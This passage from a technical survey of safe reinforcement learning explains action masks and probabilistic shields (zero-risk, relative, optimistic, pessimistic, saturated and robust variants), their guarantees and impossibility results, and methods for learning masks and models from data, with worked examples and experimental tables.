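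To explain this, Sayegh and colleagues estimated how much each input influenced the agents' decisions. Inputs that determine validity, such as free capacity, accounted for 60% of the influence in the penalised agent and 52% in the masked one. The gap is larger than the reported spread of either figure. Attention to capacity is a plausible cause of the better results, though the gap does not prove it. A correct mask keeps an agent from choosing a full server, but not from filling servers in an order that leaves no room for later tasks. An agent that has learned to use free capacity in its decisions may avoid this more often.

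## Masking actions by their risk: shields and what they can guarantee

Unlike an applicability filter, a shield can block actions that would lead to an unsafe state only many steps later. Its guarantees hold only if its model of the environment is correct.

A shield can rule out failure without ever interfering with an agent that is already safe, but only if the risk limit is zero. If some risk is allowed, no shield can always both keep agents within the limit and leave alone those that already meet it, so designers have to decide which property to weaken.

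### Ruling out all risk

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning with the zero-risk rule from the corridor example. If $W$ is the set of safe states, the mask for an applicable action is given by

$$m(s,a) = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \{s' : P(s,a)(s') > 0\} \subseteq W.$$

As in the planning problems, every safe state where a run continues has such an action, and an agent that takes only these actions never leaves $W$.

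The rule is also as permissive as possible. The shield blocks an action only if at least one of its outcomes is an unsafe state, from which every policy has some chance of failing. Any policy that takes a blocked action therefore has a failure probability above zero, so the shield never changes the choices of a policy that avoids failure with certainty.

The shield checks only one step ahead when it runs, because the computation of $W$ has already accounted for all later steps. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve can close again.

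The exact flow rates are unknown, so the shield uses an over-approximation that allows every rate in these ranges. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to failure in some environment that fits the over-approximation.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a mask before the agent chooses an action. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it also works with a finished policy that does not accept a mask. In Alshiekh and colleagues' post-shield, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

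When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the rejected action can receive either a punishment or the reward that its replacement earned. If it receives the replacement's reward, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions forever. Even punishment does not guarantee that the agent unlearns every unsafe action, so the shield has to stay active after training in both cases.

In a grid with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty. By contrast, Krasowski and colleagues found that penalising each intervention improved training when they stabilised a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Whether a penalty helps evidently depends on the task.

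Shields usually sped up learning in the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and did not change learning performance.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

The zero-risk rule is no help in a state where every action carries some risk, because it blocks them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a relative test. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest failure probability that the agent can still achieve after taking it:

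$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,V_{\min}(s').$$

The shield permits the action if

$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, at 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk, and at 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a choice. But if some action carries no risk, the right-hand side is 0, and for any positive $\delta$ only zero-risk actions pass. The test is thus more permissive than the zero-risk rule only where danger is unavoidable.

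Jansen and colleagues tried this shield on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The dots do not affect safety, so they left them out, which reduced the model of one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. They also considered only the next ten steps and analysed each ghost separately. Even so, computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core. The table shows averages over 300 training games.

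| Maze | Ghosts | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | -360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | -196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | -221 / -41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | -129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. The agent was a simple Q-learner that saw only three features, including the distance to the nearest dot. The results therefore show how much a shield helps a weak agent early in training, and a stronger agent might gain less.

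In a second task, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%, which suggests that a designer can focus the computation on a few critical places.

A softer approach reweights the actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no mask with a differentiable one that makes each action more or less likely according to its probability of being safe. This suits policy-gradient training, but the agent can still take dangerous actions. On the ledge from the corridor example, weighting *advance* by 0.9 and *retreat* by 1 would lower the probability of advancing only from 0.73 to 0.71.

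### Small risks that add up

Jansen and colleagues warn that their shield does not limit the overall failure probability. An action's $Q_{\min}$ is its risk if all later choices are as safe as possible, but the shield does not enforce such choices.

Heck and colleagues show the problem in a chain of three states. In each of the first two, the agent can take a careful action, which leads to the next state, or a risky one, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. In the third state, the only action fails with probability 0.1. The safest policy takes the careful action in both of the first two states and fails with probability 0.1.

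In both the first and the second state, the risky action has

$$Q_{\min} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19.$$

The risky action passes the test of Jansen and colleagues for any $\delta$ up to $0.1/0.19$, or about 0.53. But an agent that takes it both times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

If the risk limit is 0.2, the agent may take one risky action, for a total risk of 0.19, but not two. A test that uses only the current state cannot enforce this. Replacing the relative test with a fixed threshold does not help, because 0.19 is below 0.2 in both states.

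Jansen and colleagues also consider assuming the worst about later choices, by testing each action's highest possible failure probability instead of its lowest. With a limit of 0.2, this test works in the chain. In the first state, it allows the careful action, whose worst case is 0.19, and blocks the risky one, whose worst case is 0.271. With a limit of 0.15, it blocks both actions, even though a policy with a failure probability of 0.1 exists.

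### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues define shields generally enough to include those that remember the past. Their shield receives the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice, which may be a probability distribution over actions, and returns the choice to execute. They then state two requirements:

- **Safety:** whatever the agent's policy, the shielded agent's failure probability stays within the risk limit.
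- **Permissiveness:** if the agent's policy is within the risk limit by itself, the shield never changes its choices.

The zero-risk shield satisfies both when the limit is 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield satisfies both.

The proof uses only five states: a start, two intermediate states L and R, a goal and a failure state. From the start, the agent moves to L or R with probability 0.5 each. In either state, *finish* leads to the goal and *crash* leads to failure. The risk limit is 0.5.

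A policy that crashes in L and finishes in R fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit. A permissive shield must therefore let an agent crash in L. By symmetry, it must also let an agent crash in R. But then it also permits the policy that crashes in both, which fails with probability 1, so a permissive shield cannot be safe.

The argument works because the shield observes only the current run. When the agent proposes to crash in L, the safety of its policy depends on what it would have done in R, which the shield cannot observe. If the risk limit is zero, neither branch may contain any risk, so a shield can check each one separately.

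The example works for other risk limits with a small change. For a limit $\lambda$, let the start lead to L and R with a small probability $x$ each, directly to failure with probability $\lambda - x$, and otherwise to the goal. Crashing in one of the two states then gives a failure probability of exactly $\lambda$, and crashing in both gives $\lambda + x$.

The theorem does not apply to a program that can query the agent's policy in states the run has not visited. Such a program could build the induced Markov chain and compute its failure probability. But that would verify only one policy, and a shield is supposed to work for any policy, including one that is still learning.

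### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since a shield has no information about what the agent would do on other paths, Heck and colleagues propose two shields. The optimistic shield assumes the agent would act as safely as possible on every other path, and the pessimistic shield assumes it would act as dangerously as possible.

Both keep a running total. Let the run so far have visited the states $s_0, \dots, s_t$, let $d_k$ be the choice in $s_k$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the run follows this particular path as far as $s_k$. For a random choice, $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ is the average of the actions' values, and $Q_{\max}$ is the corresponding average based on $V_{\max}$. The incurred risk measures how much more dangerous the choices were than the safest ones:

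$$\text{risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

The optimistic shield permits the latest choice if this total is at most $\lambda - V_{\min}(s_0)$. The incurred safety measures how much safer the choices were than the most dangerous ones:

$$\text{safety} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\big).$$

The pessimistic shield permits the latest choice if this total is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \lambda$. When either shield rejects a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions in that state.

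In the three-state chain with a risk limit of 0.2, suppose the agent begins by choosing between the risky and the careful action with equal probability.

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | $V_{\min} = 0.1$ | $V_{\max} = 0.271$ |
| Value of the choice | $0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.145$ | $0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19 = 0.2305$ |
| Incurred risk or safety | 0.045 | 0.0405 |
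| Requirement | at most $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ | at least $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$ |
| Decision | permit | block |

Both decisions are reasonable. The agent fails with probability 0.145 if it is careful from then on, and with probability 0.2305 if it takes the risky action in the second state.

The optimistic shield does not prevent the second outcome. The agent reaches the second state with probability 0.45 through the risky action and 0.5 through the careful one. Taking the risky action there raises the incurred risk to $0.045 + 0.45 \times 0.09 = 0.0855$ on the first path and $0.045 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.09$ on the second. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield permits the risky action on both paths, and the overall failure probability exceeds the limit.

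The pessimistic shield makes the agent take the careful action first. This brings the incurred safety to $0.271 - 0.19 = 0.081$, above the required 0.071, so the agent may then take the risky action in the second state. Its failure probability is 0.19.

The optimistic shield permits every safe policy, but guarantees only that, for each run, some safe policy makes the same choices. The pessimistic shield guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but it may block a safe policy for as long as an unsafe one could have made the same choices. In the five-state example, the optimistic shield permits crashing in both L and R, while the pessimistic shield permits it in neither.

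The running total also provides the memory that was missing in the corridor. With a risk limit of 0.05, an agent that always advances to the ledge and then tries to cross with probability 0.5 incurs a risk of $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, which uses up the optimistic shield's whole allowance. If the agent retreats instead and later returns, the shield blocks the crossing, so the agent attempts it in half of all runs.

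The shield checks the agent's whole distribution over actions, though, not the action drawn from it. In the corridor example, the network assigns probability 0.73 to advancing from the ledge, which would give a risk of 0.073. The shield rejects this distribution and makes the agent retreat every time.

### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary in the five-state example, since a shield that forbids crashing in R could safely permit it in L. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if permitting any additional policy would make it unsafe.

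An MDP can have many saturated shields. In the five-state example, there is one for each number $p$ between 0 and 1. It permits crashing in L with probability at most $p$ and in R with probability at most $1-p$, so the total probability of crashing is at most $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, because each permits policies that the others block. Safety alone does not determine which one to use, so the designer has to decide where taking a risk is most useful.

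Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists and permits at least as much as the pessimistic one. For models with cycles, the proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no procedure for computing one, so they approximate it from a log of the agent's behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log, which consists of a history and the choice that the agent made after it.
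3. Add this choice, together with the choices leading up to it, to those the shield permits.
4. Compute the highest failure probability of any policy that the enlarged shield permits. If it exceeds the risk limit, undo the addition.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The shield is safe at every stage and gets closer to a saturated one as the log grows. Which risks it accepts depends on the order of the entries. If crashing in L comes first, the shield accepts it and must then reject crashing in R. An unimportant risk early in the log can thus make the shield reject a valuable one later.

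### Why updating at every step breaks the guarantee

The same procedure works without an existing log if the shield learns from each run after it ends. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it from the next run on.

Heck and colleagues show that doing the check immediately, so that an acceptable choice goes through the first time, breaks the guarantee even though every shield along the way is safe. Suppose an agent in the five-state example tries to crash in both L and R, and the shield has no entries yet. If the agent happens to reach L, the shield checks crashing there, calculates a total risk of 0.5 and permits it. The shield does the same if the agent reaches R, so the first run is certain to fail.

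In this case, the shield decides which branch gets the allowance only after chance has selected the branch. Updating between runs avoids this problem because the permitted choices are then fixed before the run begins.

Even with correct updates, the risk limit applies to each run separately. An agent that trains for 1,000 runs under a limit of 0.01 may fail ten times on average. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but for a physical machine the designer has to choose the limit based on the number of runs.

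### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four small models: a 5×3 grid with slippery cells and a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power management problem in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. They used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. One baseline was an additive version of Jansen and colleagues' shield, which tests the difference between two failure probabilities instead of their ratio.

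Each cell in the last four columns gives the failure probability and the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The "online" shield learns between runs, and the "memoryless" shield is built from a log and uses only the present state.

| Task and agent | Failure without shield | Risk limit | Zero-risk | Additive | Online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid, greedy | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0 / 2% |
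| Power management, greedy | 0.479 | 0.05 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% | 0.044 / 84% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.054 / 24% |
| Small drone task, timid | 0.014 | 0.2 | 0 / 55% | 0.014 / 100% | 0.009 / 81% | 0.001 / 64% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 0.912 | 0.2 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% | 0 / 16% |

The additive shield had no effect on the greedy power management agent, which failed almost ten times as often as the limit allowed. In the large drone task, the same kind of shield stayed within the limit and was more permissive than any of the shields with a guarantee. A user would therefore have to verify the result for each agent.

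The online shield blocked about a fifth of the timid drone agent's choices, even though the agent was far below the risk limit without any shield. This is one drawback of using the full history, because the shield must learn about each history separately. A memoryless shield generalises faster because one entry covers every history that ends in the same state. For the random power management agent under a limit of 0.2, the memoryless shield permitted every choice, while the online shield permitted 83%. In the drone tasks, however, ignoring the history made the memoryless shield much stricter.

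All four models have a policy that never fails, so the relative test of Jansen and colleagues behaved exactly like the zero-risk shield, as its formula implies. The pessimistic shield was also too strict, and the optimistic shield was no better than the additive one.

The computational overhead was modest. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the zero-risk shield, and never needed more than 500 MB of additional memory. However, the largest model had only 87,000 states. The share of permitted choices is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a single blocked choice may have been the only way to the goal.

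### Letting the agent divide its own risk

A shield that sees only the current run cannot know what the agent would do in other branches. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by requiring the agent to commit itself in advance. They add a number $q$ to each state, the failure probability that the agent may still use up. It starts at the risk limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action $a$, it must also assign a level $q(s')$ to every possible next state, under two conditions:

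$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,q(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge V_{\min}(s').$$

The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than it has. The second prevents it from entering a state with a risk level that no policy could stay within. The agent may also choose among actions at random, in which case the first condition applies to the average.

The guarantee follows by induction on the number of steps. A failure state has $V_{\min} = 1$, so its level must be 1, and in every other state the probability of having failed after zero steps is 0. The failure probability is therefore at most the level for zero steps. If the same holds for $k$ steps from every possible next state, the probability of failing within $k+1$ steps is at most the average of the next levels, which is at most $q$. So the failure probability never exceeds the level, whatever the agent has learned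 so far.

In the three-state chain, the agent starts with an allowed risk of 0.2. If it takes the risky action, it must assign a risk of 1 to the failure state, and the first condition becomes $0.1 + 0.9\,q(s') \le 0.2$. This leaves at most 0.111 for the second state, but another risky action would require 0.19. If the agent takes the careful action first, it can pass on the full 0.2 and take the risky action later. In the five-state example, the agent decides before the branch how to divide the risk between L and R. The saturated shields differ in how they make this same division, but here the agent can learn which division earns the highest reward.

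Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rules earns as much reward as the best of all safe policies, including those with memory. This result requires the exact values of $V_{\min}$. In practice they use upper bounds from interval iteration, since an estimate that is too low would break the guarantee. As the bounds tighten, the achievable reward approaches the optimum if some policy stays strictly below the risk limit.

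Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with PPO on six tasks with risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05. In a Pac-Man game, the safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training and reached almost the maximum reward in the four grid tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two common methods that build the constraint into the training objective, learned to respect the limits but earned much less reward. The researchers suspect that these methods converge slowly under strict limits. Training lasted at most 500,000 steps, so longer training might narrow the gap.

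The approach does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent must assign risk levels as well as choose an action. The approach therefore cannot protect an existing policy that was not designed to assign them. The agent also has a larger problem to learn, with an additional continuous input and more decisions per step.

These methods all assume known transition probabilities, at least for the part of the model that matters for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends shields to models that give only a set of possible probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) uses risk levels without a model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate.

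### Tools

Pranger and Könighofer (*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) argue that shields see limited use because convenient software is lacking. They know of only one tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, their own program Tempest, which extends Storm. Users previously had to read Tempest's output tables into their training code themselves. The new Python library TempestPy connects Tempest to Gymnasium.

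The user supplies a model in the PRISM language, a query such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, a threshold such as 0.05, and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The library computes the risk of every action once, before training. It then provides either a mask for algorithms that accept one, or a post-shield that replaces rejected actions. If no action meets the threshold, the mask permits only the least risky ones.

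Writing the model remains the hardest part. The software generates the model automatically for a collection of small grid worlds called MiniGridSafe. Users can also model other agents as opponents who make the worst possible moves, so that the guarantee does not depend on predicting their behaviour.

TempestPy uses sound algorithms by default, so its risk values are reliable. But the threshold applies to each action separately, so the failure probability of a whole run can exceed it. With a threshold of 0.2, the shield would permit both risky actions in the three-state chain, for a total failure probability of 0.271. Repeating an action can widen the gap. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.04 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, with a harmless alternative available. The action passes a threshold of 0.05 every time, but an agent that takes it 20 times fails with probability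 0.56. A user who needs to limit the failure probability of the whole run must therefore set the threshold to zero or verify the shielded agent separately.

Shields are also hard for operators to interpret, because a shield is usually a table with thousands of entries that doesn't include the reasons for blocking an action. Rieder and colleagues generate explanations in three stages. First, a small decision tree shows whether all, some or none of the actions in the current state are acceptable. A second tree gives the reason for each action, for example that a car must brake because an obstacle is less than 5 metres away. If the operator asks for more, the program lists possible runs that begin with the blocked action and continue as safely as possible, until their combined probability of failure exceeds the threshold. The decision trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield's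 table.

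## When the mask or the model must be learned

An applicability filter requires a program that determines which actions are possible, and a shield requires the probabilities of their outcomes. Often one of the two is missing. In civil engineering, for example, an action may refine a building's draft design, and only a long simulation can show whether the result still meets the project's constraints. A robot's designers may know exactly which commands it accepts but not how often its wheels slip. An agent can learn a mask or a model from experience, but its mistakes then have consequences, and any guarantee depends on the data.

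### Learning which actions are valid

Reboul and colleagues study an agent that knows everything about its MDP except the mask. It plays episodes of $H$ steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An invalid action sends it to the cemetery state described earlier, where it gets no reward for the rest of the episode.

The agent can draw conclusions about untried actions because a simple rule determines validity. Each state-action pair has a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$. Its validity score is $\phi(s,a)^\top u^*$, where $u^*$ is a hidden list of weights, and the action is valid if this score is positive. After trying any action, valid or not, the agent observes its exact score.

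Each observation is therefore a linear equation in $u^*$. The version space is the set of weights that satisfy the equations so far and lie in a known starting set, such as the ball of radius 1. A pair is *certified valid* if its score is positive for all weights in the version space, and *certified invalid* if its score is negative for all of them. Otherwise it is undecided.

Suppose there are two features, and the agent tries an action with features $(1, 0)$ and observes a score of 0.6. The first weight must be 0.6, and because the weights lie in the ball of radius 1, the second is between -0.8 and 0.8. This settles two of the following three actions:

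| Features | Possible scores | Status |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.2 to 1.0 | certified valid |
| (-1, 0.5) | -1.0 to -0.2 | certified invalid |
| (0.5, 1) | -0.5 to 1.1 | undecided |

Trying the third action would reveal the second weight and therefore the entire mask. In general, the features of an undecided action cannot be a combination of features the agent has already tested, because its score would then be known. Each mistake adds an independent equation, so an agent that avoids actions certified as invalid makes at most $d$ mistakes, however many states there are.

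The classifiers that predicted the mask in Craftax also generalised to new states, but they were sometimes wrong. A certified label is always right, provided that validity is linear in the features and the feedback contains no noise. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) allowed for noise. Its agent played Zork, a text game with over a thousand possible commands, and learned from replies such as "There are no trees to climb". It eliminated a command only when a confidence bound on the predicted rejection signal exceeded a threshold. With high probability, this never removes a valid action, but one failure is no longer enough to rule out a command, so the agent may repeat a mistake.

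Exact scores are also a strong assumption because many systems report only whether they accepted an action. Such an answer gives an inequality instead of an equation. The inequality shrinks the version space without reducing its dimension, so the limit of $d$ mistakes no longer follows.

### What the mistakes cost

Regret is the reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy, summed over all episodes. Reboul and colleagues prove an upper bound for an algorithm they call version-space optimism. Before each episode, it finds the mask in the version space that would allow the highest reward, and follows the best policy for that mask. If all the actions it takes are valid, the policy earns what the algorithm expected, which is at least as much as the best policy earns under the true mask. If one is invalid, the agent loses at most $H$ and gains an independent equation. After $T$ episodes,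 the expected regret is therefore at most

$$H \cdot \min\{T, d\}.$$

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The proof uses a row of $d-1$ doors, of which only one opens, leading to a room that pays 1 per step. A failed door reveals nothing about which of the others opens, so any algorithm has to try them one by one. For $d \ge 3$, this gives an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{H}{4} \min\{T, d-1\}.$$

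With 11 doors and 10 steps per episode, an agent fails five times on average and loses a reward of 50. The bounds for this case are 27.5 and 120.

If the agent must also learn the rewards and transition probabilities, the total learning required is the usual amount plus the amount needed to learn the mask, under some conditions on the learning algorithm.

### Testing where a mistake is cheap

The upper bound counts a loss of the full $H$ for every mistake, as if the agent could only test actions at the start of an episode. Reboul and colleagues show why this matters with a second example, in which some doors now lead to a long chain of states that gives almost as much reward as the room. At the end of the chain is a second set of doors with the same features as the first, so a door that is invalid there is also invalid at the start.

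An agent that walks down the chain and then tries an invalid door has already earned $H-2$. With $H = 100$, testing 50 invalid doors loses 5,000 in reward at the start but only 100 at the end of the chain. The optimistic algorithm still tests them at the start because it compares how much each action might earn and ignores how much reward a test would lose. An untried door could be worth $H$, and the chain is worth at most $H-1$, so the algorithm never chooses the chain.

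Their alternative, $\lambda$-planning, treats information as something to buy. It plans in a modified MDP where the agent may use certified valid actions freely, and where trying an undecided action ends the episode with a payment of $\lambda$. The algorithm sets $\lambda$ to the lowest value at which the best plan is worth as much as the optimistic estimate. This "clearing price" equals

$$\min_{\pi} \frac{\text{optimistic value} - \text{expected reward before the first test}}{\text{probability of making a test}},$$

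which is the lowest cost per expected test. In the example, it is $H$ as long as the agent knows no way into the chain, and 2 once it has found one. The expected regret is at most the sum of the prices paid for each new independent equation. The price never exceeds $H$, because the optimistic policy is among the candidates, so this bound is never worse than the earlier one.

The approach also helps when the mask changes between tasks. If the new weights are within $\rho$ of the old ones, the agent can start with a much smaller version space. Reboul and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. Their features have length at most 1, so no score can change by more than $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.13$, the agent can certify any action whose old score was above 0.13 as valid from the beginning.

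Without this head start, $\lambda$-planning was only slightly better than optimism. With it, both algorithms lost far less reward, and $\lambda$-planning did better than optimism for all but the smallest number of features, presumably because it could use the certified actions to reach a test with little loss of reward. Its advantage grew over a series of five related tasks and shrank as $\rho$ increased. But the method relies on a correct value of $\rho$. If the mask has changed more than the designer assumed, the true weights are outside the version space and certified labels can be wrong.

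### Shielding against a set of possible models

An agent with a correct mask may still not know how risky the permitted actions are. A robust MDP represents this uncertainty by assigning each state and action a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible probability distributions. The interval MDP of the orchard game was an example. One can think of it as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the worst distribution from the set. The lowest failure probability that the agent can guarantee is the smallest solution of

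$$V(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s'),$$

with $V = 1$ in failure states and $V = 0$ in goal states. For intervals, the inner maximum is easy to compute. The program gives every outcome its lower bound and then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous outcome.

This equation assumes that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. This assumption makes the model more pessimistic. On a wet floor, for example, a single unknown friction value might determine the risk of slipping everywhere, but the adversary may choose a different value for every tile. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that weaker forms of the assumption are less conservative but lead to harder problems. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov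 Decision Processes*, shows that without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory because early outcomes reveal what the adversary has chosen.

A data set can supply the intervals. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality. If the data contain an action $N$ times in a given state, the true probability of each outcome lies within

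$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

of the estimate, except with probability $\tau$. They divide the total permitted error $\delta$ equally among all transitions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval is then correct and the real MDP is one member of the robust MDP. In that case, a bound that holds for the worst member also holds for the real one.

The shield guarantees the risk limit only if the intervals are correct, and they may be wrong with probability up to $\delta$. The overall probability of failure can therefore be as high as the sum of $\delta$ and the risk limit. With 95% confidence and a risk limit of 0.01, this sum is 0.06, of which 0.05 comes from the possibility of misleading data.

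### Why estimates alone are not enough

An ordinary shield built from probabilities estimated from data can allow more risk than its limit. Suppose crossing from the ledge fails with probability 0.1, but the agent's designer does not know this and estimates the probability from 20 crossings. In 39% of such samples, the agent falls at most once, so the estimate is at most 0.05. A shield with a risk limit of 0.05 then lets the agent cross every time, at twice the permitted risk.

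*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are based on the exact binomial distribution. For 2 falls in 20 crossings, the 95% interval runs from 0.012 to 0.317. The shield must assume the upper end. It extends the risk levels of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, in which the agent divides its permitted risk $q$ among the possible next states, and now requires

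$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,q(s') \le q.$$

With a risk limit of 0.15, the agent could cross in every run if the shield had the true probability. With 20 samples, it can attempt the crossing in only $0.15/0.317$, or 47%, of runs.

| Crossings in the data | Falls | 95% interval | Runs in which the agent may cross | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.012 to 0.317 | 47% | 0.047 |
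| 100 | 10 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 85% | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 100% | 0.1 |

This calculation assumes that the probability of a fall is the only unknown. In a model with 1,000 unknown transitions, each interval needs a much higher confidence level to keep the same overall confidence, which raises the upper bound for the smallest sample from 0.317 to 0.56.

The intervals also cannot account for an outcome that is missing from the model. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions exist. If the list of outcomes for the crossing left out the fall, and no fall occurred in the data, the shield would classify the crossing as harmless. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers an alternative that requires only a minimum probability for every existing transition. If that minimum is 0.05, and an action has led to the same state 72 times in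 a row, the interval for that outcome starts just above 0.95, which leaves less than the 0.05 that another outcome would need. But a designer who does not know the outcomes may not know their minimum probability either.

The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same after the data is collected. However, the shield tolerates changes within the intervals, because the adversary may choose again on every visit. More data makes the intervals narrower, so the shield permits more actions but tolerates less change.

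### Robust shields in experiments

Galesloot and colleagues combined their shield with algorithms that improve an existing policy using a fixed data set. The shield permits an action if the worst-case probability of failing to reach a target safely stays below a threshold. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The shield helped most when data were scarce. On a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs collected more reward on average than the typical unshielded run at every data set size.

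The guarantee applies to each action separately, so small risks can still add up over a run. It also requires every state to have an action below the threshold. If a state has none, the program permits the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the failure probability of the whole run. Under every shielded policy, this probability stays within the limit for all members of the robust MDP. Conversely, the shield permits every policy that is safe in this sense, as long as the worst-case values it uses are exact. The researchers tested it on six tasks:

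| Task | States in the safety model | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming: use the fast mode at most 50 times | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming: keep a randomly changing danger level low | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Grid world: never touch a bomb | 225 | 0.5 |
| Grid world: after touching a bomb, reach a medic in time | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man: avoid the ghost | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| Pac-Man with slippery moves | 4,624 | 0.5 |

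The tests used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, at an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields stayed within the risk limit. Shields based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the limit at small and medium sample sizes. As the number of samples grew, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield with the exact probabilities. For slippery Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave such wide intervals that no shield could meet the limit.

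The tests are weak evidence of safety because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the argument rests mainly on the proof. The samples came from a simulator that the researchers could query in any state. For Pac-Man, 20,000 samples per state amount to more than 92 million for each action. A physical robot could not collect that many, and it would have to visit the dangerous states to collect them.

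### Learning the model while the agent acts

Without such a simulator, the agent has to collect the data itself. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with a list of possible transitions but no data. It trains with Q-learning, and every 1,000 episodes the program updates the intervals and computes a new shield.

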